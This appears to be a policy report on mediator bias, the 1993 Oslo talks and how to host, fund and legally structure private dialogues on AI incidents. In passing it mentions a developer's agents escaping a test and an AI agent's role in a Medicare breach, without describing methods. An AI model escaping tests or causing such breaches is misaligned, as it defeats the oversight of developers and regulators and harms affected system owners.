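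Kydd's two models are compatible because they apply to different mediation tasks. A mediator who favours A can persuade A to make a concession and can honestly warn A that B is likely to cheat, but cannot reassure B about A.

### What the statistics show

Kydd's 2003 article cites some early statistical support for mediation and for biased mediators. Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to negotiate successfully with a mediator than on their own, but this measures the effect of having any mediator, biased or not. Christopher Gelpi examined mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a country that challenged another did worse when it was allied to the mediator. Kydd would expect this result if friendly mediators persuade their own side to give way. But many of the mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have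 relied on threats and rewards rather than honest advice.

Rauchhaus tested his argument on SHERFACS, a dataset that divides each dispute into phases, so researchers can see whether the fighting eased after a third party stepped in. The dataset includes a five-point rating of each third party's bias, based on signs such as military aid, public statements and past relations. He separated "light" mediation, which helps the parties communicate, from "heavy" mediation, which includes drafting and promoting a settlement. Mediation aimed at the parties' lack of information did better than other interventions, including coercion, and impartial mediators did better than biased ones.

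Research on civil wars has more often favoured biased mediators. Summarising his own studies in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) reports that in internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003, mediators who leaned towards the government were particularly good at bringing about a negotiated settlement. He thinks this is because a settlement gives rebels recognition and power that they might abuse, and rebels can reassure the government by accepting a mediator who is on its side. According to Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, mediators who leaned towards the rebels had no effect on the chance of an agreement.

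A mediator's bias may also affect what an agreement contains. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) analysed 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that those reached with a biased mediator were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outside countries, and provisions on justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and may hurry the parties into a thin agreement, while biased ones look after their side's interests. But agreements reached with mediators who leaned towards the government were also more likely to include amnesties for it, which he warns can let people who abused human rights go free.

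Menninga's own study covers civil war mediation between 1989 and 2005. Almost half of the efforts involved more than one mediator, so she examined how their biases combined. She found that teams were more likely to produce an agreement when each side had a mediator close to it, because that mediator could reassure and inform it. The advantage held only in small teams. This balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way she had expected.

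### Why the studies disagree

The word "bias" means different things in different studies. In Kydd's models it refers to what a mediator wants, but researchers cannot observe this directly and rely on evidence such as past aid. According to Menninga, Burcu Savun distinguished in 2008 between absolute bias, which is a mediator's closeness to one side, and relative bias, which is how much closer it is to one side than to the other. For example, the United States could be a close ally of one country and almost as close to its opponent, and a study that recorded only the first alliance would misrepresent its position. Savun argued that relative bias matters more for the outcome.

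The studies also cover different conflicts and outcomes. A government and a rebel group usually differ more in strength and legal standing than two states do, so Svensson's explanation for his results may not apply to conflicts between states. An agreement with detailed provisions may also have been harder to reach than one with few details. The finding that bias improves an agreement's text and the finding that it makes success less likely may therefore both be correct.

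Another difficulty is that Svensson counted mediation as biased if any of the mediators had a bias, so some of the success he credits to bias may be due to teams that mixed biased and neutral mediators. He accepts that neutral mediators may be especially effective alongside biased ones. Su-Mi Lee's dissertation, *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (2013), similarly found that a mediator's impartiality and its interest in the dispute affected success in combination rather than separately.

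The most serious problem is that nobody assigns mediators to conflicts at random. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of easy conflicts and 20% of hard ones end in a settlement, whoever mediates. If biased mediators handle 70 easy conflicts and 30 hard ones, they settle 48 out of 100. If neutral mediators handle 30 easy ones and 70 hard ones, they settle 32. A researcher who compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that bias makes a settlement much more likely.

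Selection could make either kind of mediator look better in the data. Svensson argues in *Luxory of Choice* that parties ask for a biased mediator when they already expect to make large concessions, which would make biased mediators look good at producing substantial agreements. The same project compared outsiders with local mediators, who have ties to the people in the conflict. Local mediators tended to get less severe cases, but they still improved the chance of a settlement after the researchers allowed for this.

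Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to mediate it. Third parties with ties to one side have more reason to volunteer, and earlier research that Menninga cites found that they offer to mediate more often. If they are also less effective, as Beber believes, the record of past mediation understates what a neutral mediator could achieve. But his argument depends on biased mediators being less effective, and his evidence for this is qualitative.

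The parties can also turn down a mediator they distrust. *Biased Mediation*, an undated working paper, models parties who accept a biased mediator only if the bias is not too great, and finds that an accepted mediator can be as effective as a neutral one. If parties choose this way in practice, the data leave out the most biased mediators, and a finding that bias does little harm applies only to the moderate bias that both sides accepted.

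### What applies to a host of AI talks

The host of an AI dialogue cannot offer a treaty, threaten sanctions or enforce promises, so much of the evidence about powerful mediators does not apply to it. A private host can propose a text but has little leverage to get the parties to accept it.

A sponsor can contribute mainly by providing information, and some of that information must come from sources other than the parties. Kydd points out that a party that would bluff to its opponent will also bluff to the mediator, so a mediator who merely passes on what each side says adds nothing. Fey and Ramsay argue that this is true whatever the mediator's bias. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are more effective. For an AI incident, the equivalent would be a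 sponsor with engineers who can read the developer's logs or reproduce the failure themselves.

People with such knowledge often have ties to one side. Haig could judge whether Britain would fight because he had worked with British officials for years, but that history made him useless to Argentina. Former employees of a developer may be the best people to explain how its agents escaped a test, but a regulator might not believe them when they say the company has fixed the fault.

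By Kydd's reasoning, a host that depends on a developer's money can still warn the developer that a regulator is about to act and that handing over its logs now would harm it less than refusing. The developer has reason to believe the warning, because this host would not want it to give away more than necessary. But the host should not assure the regulator that the developer has disclosed everything. That assurance should come from someone who would rather call off the exchange than see either side misled.

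All of this assumes that participants know whom the host favours. In Kydd's models they do, so they can work out which advice to believe. If a host conceals its sponsor, a regulator may accept an assurance it would otherwise have doubted. Disclosure therefore matters even when the sponsor never interferes, yet accounts of several existing AI dialogues do not name a sponsor. Disclosure will not solve every problem, since Cyrus Eaton's sympathies were well known and still damaged Pugwash's reputation in the United States.

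The host's main power is choosing the agenda, the guests and the record, and Kydd deliberately leaves agenda-setting out of his 2003 model. This is a serious gap, because participants who can discount biased advice have no way to discount a topic that never comes up. A host could protect its sponsor without lying by scheduling a session on misuse by criminals instead of the sponsor's latest accident, inviting officials who have no power to investigate, and leaving the question that the company declined to answer out of the summary. Svensson's finding about amnesties suggests looking for this kind of favour in the written results, including in what they omit, which may matter as much as what they contain.

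Two hosts could share these choices, one trusted by the developers and the other by the governments. Brookings and Tsinghua have a similar arrangement, with one host from each country. Menninga's results give this design some support, though they come from civil wars and suggest keeping the number of hosts small. Each host could veto a misleading record, but the two could also agree to avoid every topic that embarrasses either side. A neutral body could help by bringing in hosts with ties to the parties. Sweden did something similar in the late 1980s, when it mediated between the Palestine Liberation Organization and the United States, Israel's main supporter, and so helped the United States become a peacemaker.

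Confidentiality weakens one check on a biased host. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible partly because their news media are more likely to expose a deception. Journalists cannot do this for a closed meeting whose participants have promised not to reveal who said what. The participants have to check the host themselves, by remembering which assurances turned out to be false and refusing to return. This requires a series of meetings, so the check is missing when a single meeting is held to produce an announcement.

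Fixed rules might also help. Horner, Morelli and Squintani compare mediation, arbitration and direct talks using mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies which rules lead people to reveal what they know. Kydd objects that the mediator in such models is really a machine that must sometimes let a preventable conflict happen to encourage honesty, which a real peacemaker would be unlikely to do. A host of AI talks could come closer to following such rules, because ending a session does not start a war. The host could announce in advance that it will stop an exchange if either side withholds what it promised to bring, and then do so even if the sponsor objects.

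Even a fair host may look biased. In Sri Lanka, Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' peace organisation so that the rebels could negotiate properly, and many in the Sinhalese majority concluded that Norway was on the rebels' side. The host of AI talks would face the same problem if it gave officials from a small country extra technical briefings before they met a large developer. The officials might not know what to ask without the briefings, but the developer might feel that it was facing two opponents.

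*Dispute or Mediator?*, a study of how conflicts get their mediators, found that mediation started by a third party failed more often than mediation proposed by the warring parties. The host of a dialogue would therefore do better to wait until both a developer and a government have asked for it, even if a sponsor has the money and wants to start at once.

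## Choosing a host and a funder: the Oslo talks and their lessons

In 1993 the Norwegian research institute Fafo hosted secret talks between Israelis and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) that led to their first agreement. This is the best-known case of a research institute hosting a secret negotiation. Historians still argue over whether the hosts treated both sides fairly, and a company or government invited to private talks on AI incidents would ask the same about its host.

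### From a research institute to a government channel

The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, first proposed Norway as a go-between in 1979. The Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage (2005) explains in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* that he wanted Norway largely because of its close ties to Israel and the United States. Israel gave the idea little thought until a Labour government took office in 1992. By then official talks in Washington, which excluded the PLO, were making little progress. The PLO had also lost money and allies after appearing to side with Iraq in the Gulf crisis, and Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, thought the organization was weak enough to make a deal.

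Fafo was studying living conditions in Gaza and the West Bank at the time, so it had an ordinary reason to invite Israelis and Palestinians to Norway. Its director, Terje Rød-Larsen, brought them together in Sarpsborg on 20 January 1993. Two academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, came from Israel. The three Palestinians were all PLO officials, led by Ahmed Qurei, better known as Abu Ala. Yossi Beilin, the deputy foreign minister, was the only Israeli official who knew of the meeting. Israel could therefore learn what the PLO might accept without committing itself.

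The Norwegian Foreign Ministry paid for the talks. Its deputy minister, Jan Egeland, briefly visited the first meeting, and Mona Juul, a diplomat in the foreign minister's office who was married to Rød-Larsen, helped to run the channel. The private institute that hosted the talks was therefore closely tied to the government that funded them.

At first the Norwegians booked the flights and hotels, kept up everyone's spirits and stayed out of the room. The participants agreed to keep the talks totally secret, to let each other retract any proposal, and not to dwell on past grievances. By March they had a joint draft. Under it, Israel would leave Gaza, which would come under a temporary Egyptian or international trusteeship, and Palestinians in the West Bank would gain self-government in stages.

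The talks became official in May, after Abu Ala threatened to leave unless Israel sent someone with authority. Israel sent Uri Savir, the top civil servant in its foreign ministry, and then Yoel Singer, a lawyer who had spent 20 years with the Israeli army. The Palestinians expected to work from the March draft, but Singer wrote a new one. It dropped the trusteeship, binding arbitration of disputes, and the suggestion that Palestinian self-rule would cover East Jerusalem. When the PLO returned in July with 26 demands of its own, the talks nearly collapsed.

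Norway's new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, had by then taken over much of the work. He met Arafat twice in July and pressed him to compromise. Later that month Israel offered to recognise the PLO if it accepted the Israeli draft. The two sides settled the last points on 18 August in eight hours of telephone calls between Stockholm, where Holst was with Peres, and Arafat's headquarters in Tunis. Two days later they initialled the agreement in Oslo in the middle of the night.

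The talks stayed secret until late August because few people knew about them and those who did had cover for their movements. The participants met in isolated places, the Washington talks continued, and Holst first met Arafat during an official visit to Tunisia. After May, Israel asked the Norwegians to stop telling the US government about the channel. They agreed, and deliberately misled the United States, their closest ally.

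### Working on the stronger side's terms

Waage concludes that Norway consistently worked on Israel's terms. Before Holst met Arafat, the Israelis suggested questions for him to ask, and afterwards Holst wrote to Peres about where Arafat might give way. *Postscript to Oslo* (Waage, 2008) adds that Rød-Larsen and Juul carried the letter to Israel and briefed the negotiators in person. It cites the Norwegian journalist Odd Karsten Tveit, who wrote that they also delivered Holst's full minutes. Waage found no evidence that any of them told the PLO where Israel might yield.

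The Norwegians also treated the two sides' changes to the draft differently. They scolded the PLO for backtracking when it asked for changes in July, but they had accepted Singer's much larger changes to the March draft as Israel's "red lines". During the telephone session of 18 August, the Norwegians advised the Israelis in Stockholm, while Arafat had to discuss legal details in what Waage calls rather broken English, with no international adviser beside him.

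In her view, this behaviour came from Norway's weak position rather than from sympathy for Israel. Norway's Labour party had long-standing ties to its Israeli counterpart, as Knudsen notes in a summary of her work, and those ties helped Norway get the role. But once the talks were under way, Norway had nothing to offer or threaten Israel with, and Israel could end them at any moment. Holst also had his own reasons to want a signature, including a Norwegian election that September, and pressing the PLO was the easiest way to get one.

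His eagerness didn't always serve Israel either. The Norwegians led Peres to believe that Arafat had understood the need to compromise, so the Israelis were surprised when the PLO held firm at the end of July. In Kydd's models, a mediator who mainly wants an agreement gives unreliable advice, and here even Israel, the favoured side, received unreliable advice.

The Norwegians were careful to give both delegations the same cars, the same hotel rooms and the same time to speak. Waage argues that this equal treatment made the Palestinians feel like equal partners but did nothing to reduce the difference in power, and that a weak host can only deliver what the stronger party will allow.

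### The missing files

Waage reached these conclusions without the main Norwegian records. In 2001 the Foreign Ministry commissioned her to study the talks and gave her access to its classified files, but she found no documents from January to September 1993. She relied on interviews and on letters that Peres, Beilin and other Israelis had quoted in their memoirs, so the excerpts she had were mostly ones the Israeli side had chosen to publish. Rød-Larsen and Juul publicly attacked her findings, and Rød-Larsen said she had misquoted him and lacked solid sources.

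In 2006 Norway's national archivist asked Rød-Larsen for his papers. He replied that they were private because the talks had been a Fafo project, and that he would give them to an archive abroad. He also wrote that the Israelis and Palestinians had wanted Fafo to organise the talks partly to "avoid the reporting and filing routines which civil servants are bound by". The Foreign Ministry first insisted that Juul and Egeland return any documents they held, but in 2007 it declared the matter closed.

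The papers surfaced only because police found boxes of documents in the couple's cellar while investigating their connections to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (NRK, *Professor får sjå dokument frå Rød-Larsens kjellarbod*, 2026). On 5 November 2026 the National Archives of Norway (Nasjonalarkivet) and the Foreign Ministry put several thousand pages online. According to the archive's guide, *Arkivene etter Oslo-prosessen*, the collection combines ministry documents with Rød-Larsen's own, and a small part remains closed, mainly for privacy and copyright reasons.

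Waage had predicted that the missing papers would show Norway to have been "a useful errand boy for Israel", according to Science Norway's *Epstein-friend scrutinised over secret archive*. Historians can now test that prediction. Tveit, who admired Rød-Larsen and quoted some of the papers in his 2005 book, has come closer to her view. He told Science Norway that the agreements mainly served Israeli interests and that Norway's role did not help the Palestinians.

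### Could another venue have produced a deal?

The organisers reply to Waage that a deal was possible only in a setting like theirs. Rød-Larsen made part of this case in his letter, since both sides wanted a body outside the civil service. Egeland has argued that in some conflicts a small country working quietly can do more than the "full-scale muscle-mediation" that the United States used to end the war in Bosnia (The World, 2016). He also defended the result, saying that an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war. The American diplomat Dennis Ross, who was not part of the channel, told Waage that Norway had to embrace Israel's position: "It would be no deal otherwise."

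Waage accepts much of this. She thinks the talks would not have produced an agreement without the Norwegians' constant encouragement, and that Norway probably could not have acted differently if it wanted a role. But the evidence does not support the claim that no other venue could have worked. The Norwegian channel differed from the Washington talks mainly in letting the PLO negotiate directly, and another discreet host could have done the same if Israel had accepted it.

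Waage's broader claim, that an agreement reached this way was bound to be unfair and therefore could not last, also needs caution. The 1993 agreement did fail to bring peace, but much else happened in the following years, including the murder of Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in 1995. The agreement's failure alone doesn't show how much harm the hosts' conduct did, especially as Waage says the United States treated the two sides much as the hosts did.

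A convener can learn more from what the Norwegians could have done with little effort or risk. They could have found the PLO an experienced legal adviser. They could have agreed with both sides beforehand on what they would pass on from private meetings, and asked Israel to justify its changes to the March draft, as they asked the PLO to do. Israel might have objected to some of this, but its negotiators also wanted to keep the channel open.

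### Who can afford to walk away

Whoever hosts AI talks will come under pressure to please the party that would lose least by leaving. When a developer and a foreign government discuss an incident, that party is usually the developer. After the Medicare breach, for example, Australian officials needed OpenAI to explain what its agent had done, while OpenAI could have declined a private meeting with little immediate harm to itself. A developer's own government has a stronger position if it can legally require a report.

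The convener has to choose a host and a source of money with this in mind.

| Choice | Gain | Risk | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host close to one side | That side attends and may accept unwelcome advice | The host passes information in one direction | The host treats the other side's amendments as obstruction |
| Neutral host | Neither side begins with a grievance | The host gives way to the party most able to leave | Meetings are friendly, but nobody brings records |
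| Paired hosts | Each side has someone it trusts | Slow decisions, and deals to drop awkward topics | The agenda shrinks from one meeting to the next |
| State money | Access to officials and a steady budget | The government wants a diplomatic success or intelligence | A ministry picks the guests or sets dates to suit an announcement |
| Foundation money | Distance from the companies and ministries involved | Undisclosed donors, or pressure for visible results | The host cannot explain where the foundation's money comes from |
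| Developer money | Quick funding and access to engineers | The sponsor protects its business | The sponsor's own incidents and its rivals are missing from the talks |

A host close to the developer, such as a laboratory run by its former employees, can tell the company frankly that its account of an incident is unconvincing. Choosing this kind of host makes sense when the main obstacle is getting the company to attend. With such a host, the officials need a technical adviser whom the host does not choose and a rule on what the host may repeat to each side.

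A neutral host, such as a university in a third country, suits a first meeting between parties who know little about each other. The host may, however, mistake equal treatment for a fair discussion. A company's five engineers and a small country's two officials can have equal speaking time, but the officials will waste theirs if nobody has shown them the logs. A host with no technical staff may not notice that the officials lack this information.

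Paired hosts suit talks that both sides expect to continue for years. The pair should reflect the main division between the participants, which may not be between two countries. If American and Chinese developers are meeting officials from smaller states, an American institute and a Chinese one could both be close to companies, leaving the smaller states without a host of their own.

Every arrangement raises the same questions about who sets the agenda, who drafts and who is left out. At Oslo, the change of drafter in the summer of 1993 showed who had more power well before the final text did. In AI talks, a convener should worry if the developer's lawyers write the summary and everyone else has to ask for corrections. The Palestinian delegation in Washington had kept raising Israeli settlements and international law, and leaving that delegation out of the secret channel made agreement easier.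 A developer and a government could likewise agree faster if they left out the owner of the hacked system, who would ask about compensation.

### Money from states and foundations

State money helped at Oslo because Norway could pay all the bills without asking the impoverished PLO for a share. The funding also gave the Norwegian government a stake in success. Norway gained prestige from the talks and later joined peace efforts in Guatemala, Sudan, Sri Lanka and elsewhere. A government that funds AI talks may want the same reputation, or a signing ceremony at its next summit, and may press for a hurried statement. If the country is also home to a frontier developer, foreign participants will suspect that the government wants to protect a national company.

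Foundation funding may not avoid these problems, because a foundation's independence depends on where its money comes from. Its founder may hold shares in a developer or have strong views on how dangerous AI is. The foundation may also be close to a government.

The University of Texas at Austin faced this last problem when it considered taking money from the Hong Kong-based China-United States Exchange Foundation for its new China Public Policy Center. The foundation's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, had been Hong Kong's first chief executive and was then a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body through which the Communist Party cultivates allies. Some people at the university objected, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote to its president, Gregory Fenves, to warn of Chinese propaganda. In January 2018 Fenves decided not to accept the money, citing possible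 conflicts of interest and limits on academic freedom.

Fenves was concerned about what the money might do, so the case does not show that the foundation would have interfered. The university was also under pressure from a senator from its own state, which shows that refusing one source of influence does not free an institution from others. Johns Hopkins, a private university, had accepted the foundation's money for its school of international studies. The foundation also publishes China-US Focus, the website that praised simulations as part of past expert exchanges, and this affects how much weight that praise deserves.

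Whether the host of AI talks should accept a grant would depend partly on who else is taking part. American officials might stay away from a dialogue funded by the Exchange Foundation, and Chinese experts might avoid one funded by an American defence contractor. Before accepting a grant, the host can ask each side whether the donor's name would keep anyone from attending. If it would, the host should refuse the grant, even if it believes the donor would never interfere.

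### Developers as sponsors

Developers have the clearest interest in the subject and plenty of money, but they also face the charge that their safety proposals serve their business. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to shape regulation in their own favour. Meta had a business interest too, because it gave away many of its models and stood to lose from rules that restricted this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected the accusation and said work on the risks had to start before the dangers arrived.

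A safety rule can help a large company by burdening its smaller competitors more. Suppose a sponsor proposes that every developer pay for $5 million of testing before it releases a model. One release would cost a company with annual revenue of $10 billion 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with revenue of $20 million 25%. The rule might prevent a disaster and still remove a competitor. A call for everyone to slow down also raises suspicion, because it may preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. This may help explain the cool Chinese response to the American companies' proposal of September 2026.

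The reply is that a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Its engineers see failures that outsiders cannot, and people still value an airline's safety advice even though crashes are bad for its business. Rules can also burden large developers more than small ones, as California's penalties for failing to report an incident do. And if developers paid nothing towards the talks, taxpayers and charities would pay to deal with risks that the companies create.

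Both arguments have merit, so a host does better to examine what a proposal would require than to guess the sponsor's motive. It can ask what the sponsor would have to change, and whether the sponsor would accept the rule before its competitors did. A developer is giving something up if it offers to publish its own near misses for a year, but probably not if it wants the talks to concentrate on attackers who misuse other companies' models.

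The conflict of interest is greater when the talks cover real incidents. A sponsor gains from a definition of "serious" that excludes its own recent failures, and it can influence that definition by paying for the background paper. It may also learn about a rival's weaknesses from the discussion. A developer should therefore not be the sole sponsor of talks that are likely to cover its own or its competitors' incidents.

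### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to publish the donors, with the amounts and any conditions. The list should include help in kind, such as staff or free use of a model, since Eaton supported Pugwash with secretaries as well as money. It should also cover later rewards. In 2002 Israeli politicians leaked that Rød-Larsen and Juul had each received $100,000 from the Peres Center, founded by the minister they had dealt with in 1993. Norway made Juul, by then its ambassador to Israel, return her share. The award gave critics a reason to wonder about the 1993 talks, though it does not show that anything improper happened in them.

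A host cannot publish a list of its donors while the talks are secret, but it can give the list to every participant at the start and publish it when the talks become known. Even full disclosure only gives participants a reason to be careful, and it does not help people who were never invited.

A host can refuse a sponsor more easily when several sponsors share the costs. Suppose a dialogue costs $600,000 a year. If one developer pays $400,000, the host would find it very hard to refuse that developer's requests, but if six sponsors pay $100,000 each, the host could lose one and keep five-sixths of its budget. If all six were developers, they might all prefer narrow reporting duties, so some of the money should come from elsewhere. Equal shares would also exclude poorer countries, which should be able to attend for free.

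Co-chairs from the two sides can approve the agenda together, so that a sponsor cannot set it alone. Because each co-chair could then block items that embarrass their own side, each should also have the right to add one item per meeting that the other cannot remove. A company could still refuse to say anything useful about that item, but the other participants would see it refuse.

A joint record would have answered many of the questions about Oslo. UA.News' *Norway releases thousands of pages on Oslo negotiations* reports that the papers released in 2026 include an unsigned text of 16 August 1993 that suggested jointly condemning future acts of terrorism instead of agreeing on past ones. Nobody has identified its author. In AI talks, the co-chairs could initial a short record after each session of who proposed each text and who asked for changes. They could leave a copy with an archive that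 neither the host nor the sponsor controls and agree on a date for opening it.

Such a record makes it harder for one side to write the history alone, though it can also make people more guarded. Side agreements are another weakness. In 1993 Peres promised in a secret letter to Holst that Palestinian institutions in Jerusalem could stay open. Arafat revealed the promise in a speech the following May, causing great embarrassment in Israel. A developer that privately promised one government early warnings could expect similar trouble when other governments found out.

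Finally, each party should be able to reject the host before the talks begin and dismiss it later without giving a reason. This right is most useful to a party that has an alternative to the talks. Abu Ala's threat to leave in May 1993 led Israel to send a senior official, but by August the PLO was too weak and too close to recognition to walk out over the hosts' behaviour. A developer could also use the right to get rid of a host that asked hard questions. Naming a reserve host at the start would help with both problems, because either side could then dismiss the first host without ending the talks.

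## Choosing participants, clearing legal limits and setting confidentiality rules

Once both sides have accepted a host, the host has to decide whom to invite, what they can legally discuss and how much of the meeting to keep private. These decisions affect each other. For example, serving officials can act on what they hear, but their notes may become public records. A promise of secrecy also offers little protection to an engineer whom a court can order to testify.

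### People with influence but no office

In 1971 Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, began holding "problem-solving workshops" on the Arab-Israeli conflict. Over four decades he brought influential Israelis and Palestinians together for more than 70 confidential sessions to discuss each side's needs and fears without negotiating terms. He told Michelle Nicholasen for *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman* that he preferred people who were "politically influential but not bound by an official position", such as parliamentarians, journalists and former officials. He considered foreign ministry staff too constrained because others might take anything they said as policy.

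Peter Jones, who runs unofficial dialogues at the University of Ottawa and wrote the handbook *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, describes a similar approach in *Canadian Government Executive*. Organisers often invite retired senior officials, who know how government works and can get new ideas heard there. But there are few such people, and they tend to think alike. This leads to what Jones calls the "autonomy dilemma", in which people close to government may only repeat its positions, while officials may ignore a more independent group. Kelman and his colleague Stephen Cohen had already noted in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* that changing participants' minds and influencing policy might require different people.

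An engineer at an AI developer is in much the same position as Kelman's foreign ministry official. Anything the engineer says about an incident may look like the company's position, and the company can punish the engineer for saying too much. Former employees have more freedom, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. The host should therefore ask the company to authorise its engineers in writing to discuss a particular incident, and tell the other participants what the authorisation covers.

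For talks on an incident, each side could send two former officials, three engineers who have worked on the problem, and one person who can take a proposal to the head of the company or ministry. In a three-hour session, each of the 12 participants would have 15 minutes to speak, compared with six minutes in a group of 30. Lawyers can clear the agenda beforehand and wait in the next room, since people are likely to say less with a lawyer listening.

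### Meeting the same people again

Kelman's workshops were single events until 1990. Each side first met the hosts separately for four or five hours, then the two sides spent two and a half days together. In autumn 1990, a group agreed to meet three times over the following year. The Gulf crisis and war had damaged trust between the members, and Kelman (2010) recalls in *Looking Back at My Work* that they spent most of the first two meetings rebuilding it. They were not ready to work on the difficult issues until the third meeting, in August 1991.

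Soon afterwards, four of the group's six Palestinian members joined the official negotiating team. Several Israeli members took senior government posts the next year. Kelman found this encouraging, but he had to replace experienced members just as they became most influential. Organizers of AI talks can expect more such turnover, because engineers often move between rival companies. They should decide at the start whether a seat belongs to the participant or the employer.

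Repeated meetings also take a lot of time. Saunders, Diamond and colleagues report in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that most international workshops last three to five days and take place every few months. Three four-day meetings a year would take up 12 of an engineer's working days, plus travel. A host could keep the same former officials throughout and bring in engineers only for the sessions that need them, though the engineers would have less chance to build trust.

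### The 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, adapted this kind of advice for unofficial talks that include Americans and Chinese. They recommend inviting mainly technical experts who are well connected, follow the agreed rules and will look beyond official positions. Participants should also understand that some of them have little influence over their employers. Otherwise, when a company does something its employee argued against in the meeting, the others may think the employee was insincere.

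The guide favours including other countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between the United States and China. But most other countries with leading AI experts are American allies, which could make the Chinese participants feel outnumbered. Apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten largest producers of AI research that was not clearly a US ally. Guest and colleagues do not recommend a particular rate of turnover. New participants create more relationships, while repeated meetings strengthen existing ones.

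The guide suggests handing a problem to a few specialists if the whole group gets stuck on it. It cites Jones, who thought Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a broader group from the two countries could not. Security engineers from rival companies could play a similar role after an AI incident.

Guest and colleagues acknowledge limits in the evidence for their advice. They drew on three past cases, found without a systematic search: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of AI ethics workshops that began in 2019. They also used two practitioners' handbooks, including Jones's, which deal mainly with violent conflict. The rest of the advice came from their own work in AI governance, which had given them limited experience of such dialogues. They did not compare dialogues that followed the advice with those that did not.

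Asilomar is some evidence against the guide's preference for confidentiality. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, thought that inviting journalists gave the conference's recommendations more legitimacy, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted them. The guide is also less useful for talks about actual incidents. It concentrates on possible future catastrophic accidents and suggests spending little time on military uses of AI, including cyberattacks. Following that advice would leave little time to discuss the Hugging Face break-in, which was a cyberattack.

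### Dealing with foreign governments

Participants also have to obey the law, whatever they have promised each other. The laws have many exceptions and change often, so a host needs legal advice in every country involved.

The Logan Act of 1799 forbids US citizens to deal with a foreign government without US authority in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years (text in Seitzinger 2006, *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority*, a report for Congress). Private citizens remain free to talk to foreign scholars who are not acting for their governments, although it can be hard to tell which scholars are. The Act would be very unlikely to apply to a company that explained its own agent's behaviour to Australia, since the US government had no dispute with Australia about it.

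A public accusation of violating the Logan Act is a greater danger than prosecution. Grand juries indicted two people in the nineteenth century, but no court has convicted anyone. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Seitzinger's warning that the Act is still "at least a potential point of challenge". Politicians have invoked it against Vietnam War activists, sitting senators and a former attorney general who tried to resolve the Tehran hostage crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hosts can reduce the risk by stating at the start that participants speak only for themselves and will not negotiate, and by keeping the discussion on AI rather than wider disputes between the countries.

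The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register with the US Justice Department if they try to influence American policy at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, organisation or person. It exempts academic and scientific work unless that work includes political activity. In June 2010 Kelman's Israeli and Palestinian participants asked the hosts to pass their ideas on to American officials. A host that did this for Chinese participants might have to register, depending on how much control the participants had over what the host said.

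In February 2025 the US attorney general told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under this law for conduct that resembled traditional espionage, but civil enforcement continued. A host can ask the Justice Department for an advance opinion. It can also set its own agenda, accept foreign money only if it comes without instructions, and let American participants give their own account of the talks to their government.

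### Export controls

US export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology to foreigners, even by word of mouth. If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in San Francisco, this counts as an export to China unless the listener is a permanent US resident. The rules cover some information about advanced chips, hacking tools and dangerous pathogens. They do not cover published information, but presenting something at a closed meeting does not count as publishing it.

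The controls on hacking tools contain an exception for sharing information to report a software weakness or respond to a cyber incident, if the recipients are responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the repair. After an AI incident, a developer could therefore explain an attack to the foreign owner of the hacked system, but the exception might not cover giving the same explanation to a group of scholars a month later.

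The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which Americans generally need a licence to give even ordinary unpublished technology. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. A host that invited Z.ai engineers to discuss the Hugging Face case would need to check what the American participants could tell them.

These rules are still changing. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind a new rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. In late November 2026 Congress was considering three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). Because of this uncertainty, hosts usually keep to published material and general concepts, or have a lawyer approve the slides. If the discussion requires controlled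 details, the developer can apply for a licence, but this could delay the meeting by months.

### Rival companies in one room

Competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. In the United States, the main provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act. Companies may generally tell each other how a model failed, but exchanging prices, release dates or hiring plans could help them coordinate their business. Under EU law, a single meeting can be enough for a violation.

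An agreement to delay new models for safety reasons would be legally riskier than an exchange of technical information, because it would limit what the companies offer their customers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, so developers that privately agreed to slow down could not count on good intentions to protect them. They would be safer if a law or a government order required the delay. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for the government to be given the power to halt development of dangerous models.

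A host can have a competition lawyer approve the agenda and stop any discussion of future business plans. After the meeting, each company should decide for itself what to change. If the companies want to act together, they can first ask the Justice Department whether it would object. Officials who attend cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful.

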